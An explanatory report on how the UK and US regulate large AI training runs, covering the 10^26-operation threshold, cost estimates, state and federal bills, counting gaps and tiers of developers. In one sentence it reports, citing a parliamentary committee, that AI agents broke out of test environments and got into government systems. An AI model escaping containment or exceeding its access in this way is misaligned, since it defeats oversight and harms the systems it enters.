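# Regulating large AI training runs in the United Kingdom and the United States

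## What a large training run is and why governments single it out

A training run is the computation that turns data into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies attempt them. Since 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have both explored rules that would apply to companies based on the size of their runs. Some proposals would require a company to report a run or publish a safety plan, and stricter ones would require it to get permission before starting a run. As of early December 2026, neither country has a national statute of this kind, though several American states have passed laws and bills are pending in Congress.

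"Size" here means the amount of arithmetic used in training. This is an odd thing to regulate, because the arithmetic itself is harmless and people who worry about AI mostly worry about what a finished model can do. The choice makes more sense once you know how a model is made.

### How a model is made

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, code and images. The model predicts the next piece, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount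 of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction.

A freshly pre-trained model is not yet much of a product, because it may well respond to a question with more questions. The developer next fine-tunes it, which repeats the training procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers do much of their safety training in these later stages, including teaching the model to refuse certain requests, so a company can for a while have a capable model on its servers that does not yet refuse anything.

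Using a model after training is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model answers questions or carries out tasks. The computing power this takes is called inference compute. The boundary between training and inference is blurry, because training by reinforcement learning consists largely of the model producing attempts. The first users are normally the company's own staff, who may work with a model for months before any customer sees it. This is called internal use. If the company then releases the model, it can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model.

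### Operations, chips and dollars

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Each operation is called a FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and most of the American laws set it at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. In the legal sense, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds the threshold, and a frontier developer is an organisation that has trained one or begun to.

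These numbers mean little without a machine attached. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its yardstick, with an on-paper speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. On the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers have often used for training, the speed is about half that. No chip reaches its paper speed in practice, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with a simple formula:

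cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that goes to useful work, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs roughly $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in about 47 days. The ends of their ranges give costs from $120 million to $560 million. They chose the utilisation range for H800 chips, a variant with slower memory and slower links between chips, so a leading American laboratory would probably pay an amount nearer the low end.

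That sum covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Before it, a company also pays for smaller experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that less than 10 per cent of it went to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23 and 12 per cent. These figures cover only three companies and are highly uncertain. But if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from the leading companies can avoid much of the expense, which matters to anyone drafting a rule.

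### Who can afford the largest runs

Roughly five companies carry out the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranking at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The totals also include chips that serve customers. About half of OpenAI's 2025 total went on research and training.

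OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The providers' data centres, buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling, now draw as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Renting matters to regulators because, for some of the biggest runs, the cloud provider also knows roughly how many chips the developer is using and for how long.

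Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest run it had recorded by mid-2026 was Grok 4, at around 5×10^26 operations. Developers often don't disclose these figures, so there may well have been larger runs. The most expensive known run now costs about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Meanwhile, older runs become cheaper to repeat. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* that one site could repeat GPT-4's training run more than twenty times in a month. Only a few firms can carry out the largest runs at any given moment, but more firms become able to carry out a run of any fixed size over time.

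### The case for acting at the training stage

Training compute appeals to people drafting rules mostly for practical reasons. They want to know whether a planned model will be dangerous, but nobody can reliably tell. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), three researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the problem to the White House in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. They wrote that no method could reliably establish from a model's design and data whether it would have a given dangerous capability, and that some capabilities appear suddenly as models grow. The planned number of operations, by contrast, is available before the run starts, and it had historically tracked the breadth and depth of what models could do fairly well. A regulator can also use a compute threshold to identify the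 data centres able to perform that many operations within a set time or budget, and monitor them.

Fist and colleagues conceded in the same submission that a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities each year, because better algorithms get the same abilities out of fewer operations. They therefore wanted flexible thresholds, along with tests and risk assessments of each model.

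Cost is another reason to single out large training runs. A company that spends $200 million on a run does so deliberately and can afford a compliance department, while a university group or a start-up fine-tuning somebody else's model normally stays far below the threshold. American sponsors rely heavily on this argument. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican backer of the FRONTIER Act now before the House, said that it covers only a "handful of companies", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

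Governments need a reason beyond the convenience of regulating by compute to step in before a model is released. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of voluntary practices published days before the country's first AI safety summit, gave the reason that a dangerous model can do damage without being released, because it can leak, be stolen, or cause harm during internal use.

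A finished model is a set of files, so anyone who steals them gets the product of the entire run without paying for it. If the theft happens early, the copy may lack safeguards the developer meant to add later. Even if it happens late, as Fist and colleagues point out, a little fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities using a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original run. Regulators cannot recall copies once they are in circulation.

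The internal-use argument seems much harder to dismiss now than it did in 2023. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments and got into government systems. It lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

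These arguments support two separate decisions. Cost and measurability are reasons to use compute to determine which companies a rule covers. Theft and internal use are reasons for the duties to begin before release. A legislature can accept either set of reasons without the other. The American state laws use compute to determine who is covered. They require a developer to publish a report on each model when it releases it, but its safety plan must also address internal use.

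### The case for regulating use instead

The main objection to regulating training is that harm comes from use. A model does nothing until someone gives it a task, and a model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis could help a poisoner with the same steps. On this view, the law should apply to the fraud, the break-in or the negligent medical advice. A court then has a victim and a set of facts to examine, and regulators of medicine or banking often have powers already. A rule on training applies before anyone knows which models will cause harm. Every large developer therefore has to pay for precautions, including those whose models would never have hurt anyone, and the rule may slow down useful models along with dangerous ones.

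This seems right for harms that are common, visible and traceable to someone who can pay. It works less well when a criminal beyond the court's reach uses a stolen model, or when thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model. It also works less well for internal use, where the developer is the user and the public may never hear what happened. And punishing someone after an epidemic does not undo the harm. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the danger comes from rare and irreversible events or arises before release, which is a factual question. Someone who expects AI harm to consist mainly of scams and bad advice has little reason to care about training runs.

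Politicians in both countries distinguish between regulating the development of AI and regulating its use. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer asked whether ministers would consider regulating at the point of development as well as the point of use. On the same day, two members of Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models but leave them free to regulate what happens after deployment.

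In practice, it is hard to separate rules on the use of AI from rules on its development. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Washington policy group Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a state law on chatbots. Such a law concerns use if it governs how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a court could reasonably call it a rule on development if complying means changing how the company trains or tests the model beforehand.

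### Who makes the rules

The British body with the most technical knowledge of AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in November 2023. It tests advanced models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains. New powers would have to come from Parliament, where the government normally controls what passes. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a national AI law because it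 could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models and is part of the Department of Commerce. Commerce can also issue regulations under powers that Congress has given it, and the Great American AI Act would give it more. Congress has produced many AI bills but no statute on large training runs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. This left legislation to the states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier-model bills closely resemble one another. The latest attempt at a national version is the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026)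 describes as drawn from the Great American AI Act.

### Main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

| Instrument | Date | Country | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | October 2023 | UK | Voluntary guidance |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | US | Revoked January 2025 |
| King's Speech pledge to legislate on the most powerful models | July 2024 | UK | No bill introduced |
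| Commerce Department reporting rule | September 2024 | US | Proposed, never finalised |
| SB 1047 | September 2024 | US (California) | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | US (California) | In force |
| RAISE Act | December 2025 | US (New York) | Enacted |
| SB 315 | By June 2026 | US (Illinois) | Passed by legislature; awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| Executive order on pre-release model testing | June 2026 | US | Issued; participation voluntary |
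| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | US | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | US | Introduced in the House |
| AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | October 2026 | UK | Tabled by the government |

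## Setting the threshold and counting the compute

A law regulating large training runs has to define "large" clearly enough for a company's lawyers to apply. The definition needs a compute threshold, a rule for which computing counts toward it, and a point at which a developer becomes covered. Most American versions add a test of the company's size. The British government has published no bill on large runs, so a British drafter would probably start from the American wording, nearly all of which comes from a stopgap in a 2023 executive order.

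### Where 10^26 came from

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to choose which powerful models companies must report on, and to require those reports. Until Commerce chose them, companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order counts both kinds, so developers can't avoid the threshold by switching between whole numbers (integers) and numbers that can have fractional parts (floating-point). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

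The 10^26 threshold seems to have been chosen more for timing than for any measured danger. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing on the order. According to Scharre, an official explained that the threshold would exclude every current model but probably cover the next generation. GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, had used about a fifth of that amount of compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute for leading models was doubling every six months, so a fivefold gap would close in about 14 months. Scharre also told Henshall that experts did not know how to define a dangerous model directly. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary.

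Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047 and later SB 53, argued that the threshold should start above existing models because developers had already tested those for highly hazardous abilities, and the evidence indicated that they could not cause critical harm. His remarks appear in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that a model of that size might be needed to cure cancer. That objection is fair against a rule that forbids such training runs, but much weaker against one that requires the developer to publish a report.

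The threshold is the total number of operations used in a training run, but people often mistake it for a speed. The KSL article, for example, describes it as a number of operations per second. The executive order had a separate speed threshold for data centres of 10^20 operations per second, which about 100,000 H100 chips could reach in theory using 16-bit arithmetic.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then its 10^26 threshold had spread. California adopted it in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's original RAISE Act also required that the computing cost more than $100 million, as SB 1047 had done. The amended version dropped the dollar figure and followed California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,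 2026). Illinois also uses 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws.

The threshold of 10^26 operations reached Congress in July 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The introduced copy prints it as "10✖26", literally 260 operations. This is evidently a typesetting error, because the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), gives 10^26.

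Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act kept the lower threshold for biological models. Both apply only to foundation models, which they define as models with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences would probably not meet that definition, however much compute it used.

### Working out the operations and the bill

A standard approximation gives the compute for pre-training:

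operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word. For every token, producing the prediction takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only those go into the formula.

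Take a model with 5×10^11 parameters (500 billion) and 4×10^13 tokens (40 trillion):

6 × 5×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations

This model therefore exceeds the threshold by a fifth. Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example (H100 chips, 16-bit arithmetic, 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour), the run needs about 135 million chip-hours and costs about $270 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 56 days.

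The cost depends heavily on the inputs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did the same calculation with more favourable inputs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's theoretical speed, and 40 per cent utilisation. The table shows the cost of a run of exactly 10^26 operations under different assumptions.

| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost | Days on 100,000 chips |
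|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 25% | $2.00 | 112 million | $225 million | 47 |
| H100, 8-bit | 25% | $2.00 | 56 million | $112 million | 23 |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 40% | $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million | 14 |
| A100, an older chip, 16-bit (Clark) | 60% | $0.80 | 148 million | $119 million | 62 |

Clark then added 50% for bugs and hardware problems, which brought the 8-bit H100 figure to $104 million. That is close to the $100 million that California and New York once wrote into their bills. But a company could fall below a dollar threshold by negotiating a cheaper contract or waiting a year for prices to drop, and neither would change its model or the number of operations used to train it.

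Raising the exponent by one multiplies the cost by ten. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Clark estimated that a run of that size would cost about $10 million, with the same allowance for problems, and predicted that the threshold would cover many more companies than officials expected. Reaching the executive order's biological threshold of 10^23 would cost about $225,000 and take a hundred chips 47 days, based on the 16-bit figures above, so a well-funded university laboratory could have crossed it.

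### A model that crosses the line late

Now take a smaller model, with 3×10^11 parameters and the same 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 7.2×10^25 operations, comfortably below the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens of chosen examples adds 1.8×10^22, which is a rounding error. Then the developer begins reinforcement learning, and the model makes 500 million attempts at various tasks, each 30,000 tokens long. That is 1.5×10^13 tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six, so this stage adds:

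8 × 3×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 operations

The total is now 1.08×10^26, and the model is over the line purely because of reinforcement learning.

The executive order had no rule on whether compute used after pre-training counted towards the threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count it, in nearly identical words. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Without this rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work from pre-training into later stages. The rule also prevents a developer from resetting the count by renaming an updated model. A model released below the threshold may cross it months later through updates.

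In this example, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on whether the computing used to produce the attempts counts. Producing text is inference, and a developer might argue that only the learning is training. On that view, reinforcement learning adds 2.7×10^25 operations, and the total of 9.9×10^25 is below the threshold. The argument looks weak, because both texts count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which cannot happen without attempts. It is less clear whether the computing that a separate grading model uses to score the attempts also counts.

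When a start-up downloads an open-weight frontier model and adjusts it slightly, the adjusted model's compute total includes the original training run. SB 53 protects the start-up, since a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than the threshold amount. The FRONTIER Act applies to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it is less clear whose computing power counts. The sponsors probably did not intend to cover the start-up, but the California wording protects it more clearly.

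### What the definitions leave open

Neither text has a method for measuring operations, and the formula's result can differ from the number of operations the hardware performed. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. In the extreme case, this adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the formula's 6 to 8. A model with 8×10^25 operations by the formula would then have used almost 1.07×10^26 on the hardware. The laws refer to computing power used, which favours the hardware figure, but developers and outside analysts usually quote the formula's result.

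Failed work raises a similar question. When a chip breaks in the middle of a run, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the weights and loses whatever came after it. If Clark's allowance of an extra 50% is roughly right, a model with 7×10^25 useful operations could take 1.05×10^26 in total. Abandoned runs and the small experiments before a final run are easier to exclude, since none of their weights end up in the finished model. Final runs take only a small share of research computing, so counting all the experiments would extend the rules to developers whose models were far below the threshold.

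Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written, is a harder case. If a model with 10^12 parameters writes 10^13 tokens for a new model to learn from, it uses 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The natural reading is that this work comes before the original training run and so falls outside the count. A developer could then generate attempts at tasks in advance, keep the successful ones and train on them as ordinary examples. The result would resemble reinforcement learning, but the total would leave out the compute used to generate the attempts.

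Distillation is the biggest gap. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original act explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. On the 16-bit figures above, $5 million buys about 2.2×10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of the general threshold. The amendment removed this provision, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent.

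A company that distils its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, although the smaller model may not count as a frontier model. A competitor that distils another company's model through that company's public service can stay outside the law completely. Covering that competitor would be complicated because almost any new model is trained on some AI-written text from the internet, and a court would have to decide how much amounts to distillation.

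A drafter could close most of these gaps with a page of counting rules. The rules could count every operation in any run whose weights carry over into the finished model, plus the compute used to generate its training data. This would be harder to evade, but it would require more bookkeeping, and someone would have to decide how to divide the compute behind a dataset used to train five models. Leaving the points vague is easier for legislators and probably does little harm while the leading developers are far above the threshold. The vagueness matters most for companies close to the threshold, which are also the least able to afford a dispute.

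### When coverage begins

A training run lasts weeks, so the definition must also specify whether a developer becomes covered on the first day or only once the total passes 10^26. For the 500-billion-parameter model above, the second option would delay coverage until 47 days into a 56-day run. By then the unfinished weights are already worth stealing, and staff may be trying out early versions. If coverage began only at release, it would start even later, and a developer that kept its models for internal use would never be covered.

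SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training" of, a frontier model and who has used, "or intends to use", enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that starts a run planned to use 1.2×10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. Its intent is not hard to prove, because booking 100,000 chips for two months requires a budget and a schedule.

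The FRONTIER Act uses the words "initiated the training of", but it defines a frontier model by the computing the developer has already used, so no such model exists on the first day of a run. A court could read "initiated" as referring to the planned size of the run, or as covering only runs that have passed 10^26 operations and are still going, which would delay coverage until day 47. Adding California's phrase "intends to use" would remove the doubt.

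A developer's intention does not settle every case, because it can change. The developer of the smaller model might plan to stop at 7.2×10^25 operations, then decide to continue when early reinforcement learning goes well. Under SB 53, it becomes covered when the plan changes. If coverage depends only on the compute used so far, it becomes covered a little over three-quarters of the way through the reinforcement learning stage.

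Early coverage also doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish a safety framework before a run ends. Once the FRONTIER Act has been in force for a year, a developer that newly qualifies for its middle tier has 90 days to publish one. Even if coverage starts on the first day of a 56-day run, the deadline falls about a month after the run ends.

When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training starts if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold makes it easy for developers to tell in advance but hard for outsiders to check, because only the developer has the full records.

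### Which developers face the heavier duties

Developers that cross the compute threshold face the lightest duties, and most American versions use a financial test to decide which developers face more. SB 53 makes a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million and also covered some models below the compute threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, these changes were among several made to address opponents' concerns.

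The FRONTIER Act has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. There is no money test. It has to publish a report on each new model it releases and report serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
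- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess its safety measures.

A developer must meet both money tests to enter either of the upper tiers, and the figures include its affiliates. Four invented developers show how this works. Revenue and spending are totals for the past 36 months.

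| Developer | Largest run | Revenue | AI development spending | FRONTIER Act tier | SB 53 tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell | 3×10^26 | $0 | $12 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Start-up selling a coding assistant | 1.2×10^26 | $80 million | $1.4 billion | Large | Frontier developer |
| AI subsidiary of a supermarket chain | 2×10^26 | $300 billion with its parent, $20 million without | $6 billion | Large | Large |
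| Chatbot company | 8×10^26 | $25 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Large |

The research laboratory has spent more than enough for the top tier and has trained a larger model than the start-up, but it stays in the bottom tier because the top tier requires meeting both tests and the laboratory has no revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, would not have covered the laboratory at all, because even its basic tier required more than $50 million in annual revenue. The July bill dropped the revenue requirement for the basic tier but kept one for the top tier. If the laboratory never releases a model, it must report incidents but do very little else, although internal use is one of the main reasons for regulating training.

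Using the spending test alone for the upper tiers would fix this. Replacing "and" with "or" would also cover the laboratory, but then every company that crossed the compute threshold and had $50 million in sales would count as a large developer, however little it spent on AI. The Commerce Department could not solve the problem by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

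The supermarket subsidiary's tier depends on its parent's revenue, but the FRONTIER Act appears to contain another drafting error. It defines an affiliate as an entity linked to another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. Only the subsidiary's own $20 million in revenue would then count, and it would drop to the bottom tier. SB 53 avoids this by covering both direct and indirect control.

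The $1 billion spending test may not exclude many developers that do their own research. Going by the shares Denain and Wu estimated, a developer whose final run costs $225 million spends roughly $1 billion or more on research computing in total, not counting salaries. A company that copies others' methods could spend much less, as could a retailer that trains only one model.

The bill's definition of spending includes development, training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the accounts record the money as an immediate expense or a long-term investment. It does not list the cost of serving customers. A company that builds a data centre both to train models and to serve customers would have to divide the cost, and the bill provides no method for doing so. This won't matter to the largest developers, which are far above $10 billion however they divide the cost, but it could determine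 the tier of a company like the supermarket's subsidiary.

The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also measure money over different periods. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's status depends on the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. SB 53 uses the last full calendar year. A start-up that launches a product in January and takes in $2 billion by December would not become a large developer in California until the following January, while under the federal bill its status could change within weeks.

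## Whether training compute still tracks danger, and what could replace it

Counting training operations carefully only helps if the total is a decent guide to danger. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with few operations, which leaves the public exposed. It can also cover a harmless model trained with many, which costs developers money and takes up the time of governments that have few AI experts. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a lower threshold catches more harmless models along with more dangerous ones.

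Nearly all the research on this question measures what models can do, usually with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It can show that compute has become a worse guide to capability, but it is only indirect evidence of danger, which also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model.

### The 2024 debate

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for using compute. More compute lowers a model's prediction errors predictably, a pattern called a scaling law, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler accepted that each step in this reasoning loses precision, so they proposed using the threshold only as a first filter to identify which models a regulator should examine. Tests would then determine which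 safeguards a model needed. A law could require precautions from the start, provided that developers could drop them if the tests found little risk.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute tracks danger too poorly to base policy on. She pointed out that no government had justified 10^26 over any other number. Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but researchers had a poor record of predicting when particular abilities would appear. Small models were also overtaking big ones. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

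These comparisons are weaker than they look because they mostly concern parameters, and a small model trained on far more text can use a good share of a larger model's compute. Still, they show that size alone was already a rough guide. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited function a threshold could serve. The two sides agree on a fair amount, including that compute should not be the only basis for deciding on safeguards.

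Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that the stages after pre-training took 10 to 20 per cent of training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. The American definitions that count those stages now look like the better choice.

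### Dangerous models below the threshold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, and assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(operations) + b

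Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the team compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is uncertain. The value of k comes from three families of four models each, and the resulting range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

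*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The analysis tracks which model needed the least training compute to reach each capability level. A weighted average across levels, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a factor of 60 per year, while the median is 16. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the published estimates between 3 and 60.

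The table applies these rates to a capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the White House chose that number. Costs are based on $225 million per 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example, and don't account for any fall in chip prices.

| Yearly reduction | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (low estimate in *The Closing Window*) | 3.3×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 | $8.3 million |
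| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7×10^25 | 4.6×10^23 | $1 million |
| 16× (MIRI, median) | 6.3×10^24 | 2.4×10^22 | $55,000 |
| 60× (MIRI, weighted average) | 1.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^20 | $1,000 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, since it implies that a frontier training run from 2023 would cost no more than a laptop. But even the top row implies that any well-funded start-up could afford a run that was once limited to a handful of companies.

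Some evidence suggests that small developers gain less than these averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models without certain well-known improvements, removing them one at a time or together, and measured how much more compute the models needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from changes that help more at larger scales, chiefly the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one.

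This eases the concern about people training dangerous models from scratch on a few chips. It is much less informative about a company training with 10^25 operations, because the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the conclusions about larger models are extrapolations. If gains grow with scale, they may be largest for developers just below the threshold.

Inference compute also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a developer can have a model reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason for longer, scored 2.29, while GPT-4.5, a large model without extended reasoning, scored 2.09. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it unlikely that OpenAI's "mini" models had crossed 10^26 operations. GPT-5 scored 2.65, about a year's progress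 ahead of GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute. A model can therefore outscore one trained with more compute, but this does not show that training compute has stopped mattering, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 probably would not repeat the pattern.

Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from extra inference compute level off, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Longer reasoning also costs the user money on every task, and models above the threshold benefit from it too.

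Adding inference to the legal total would not work well, because any popular model would eventually cross the threshold by answering ordinary questions. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^12 operations per token, so serving 100 trillion tokens to customers would take 10^26 operations. A single dangerous task that took 10 million tokens of reasoning would add only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth as many. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) therefore treats training compute as a first screen and looks for separate controls on how people use models.

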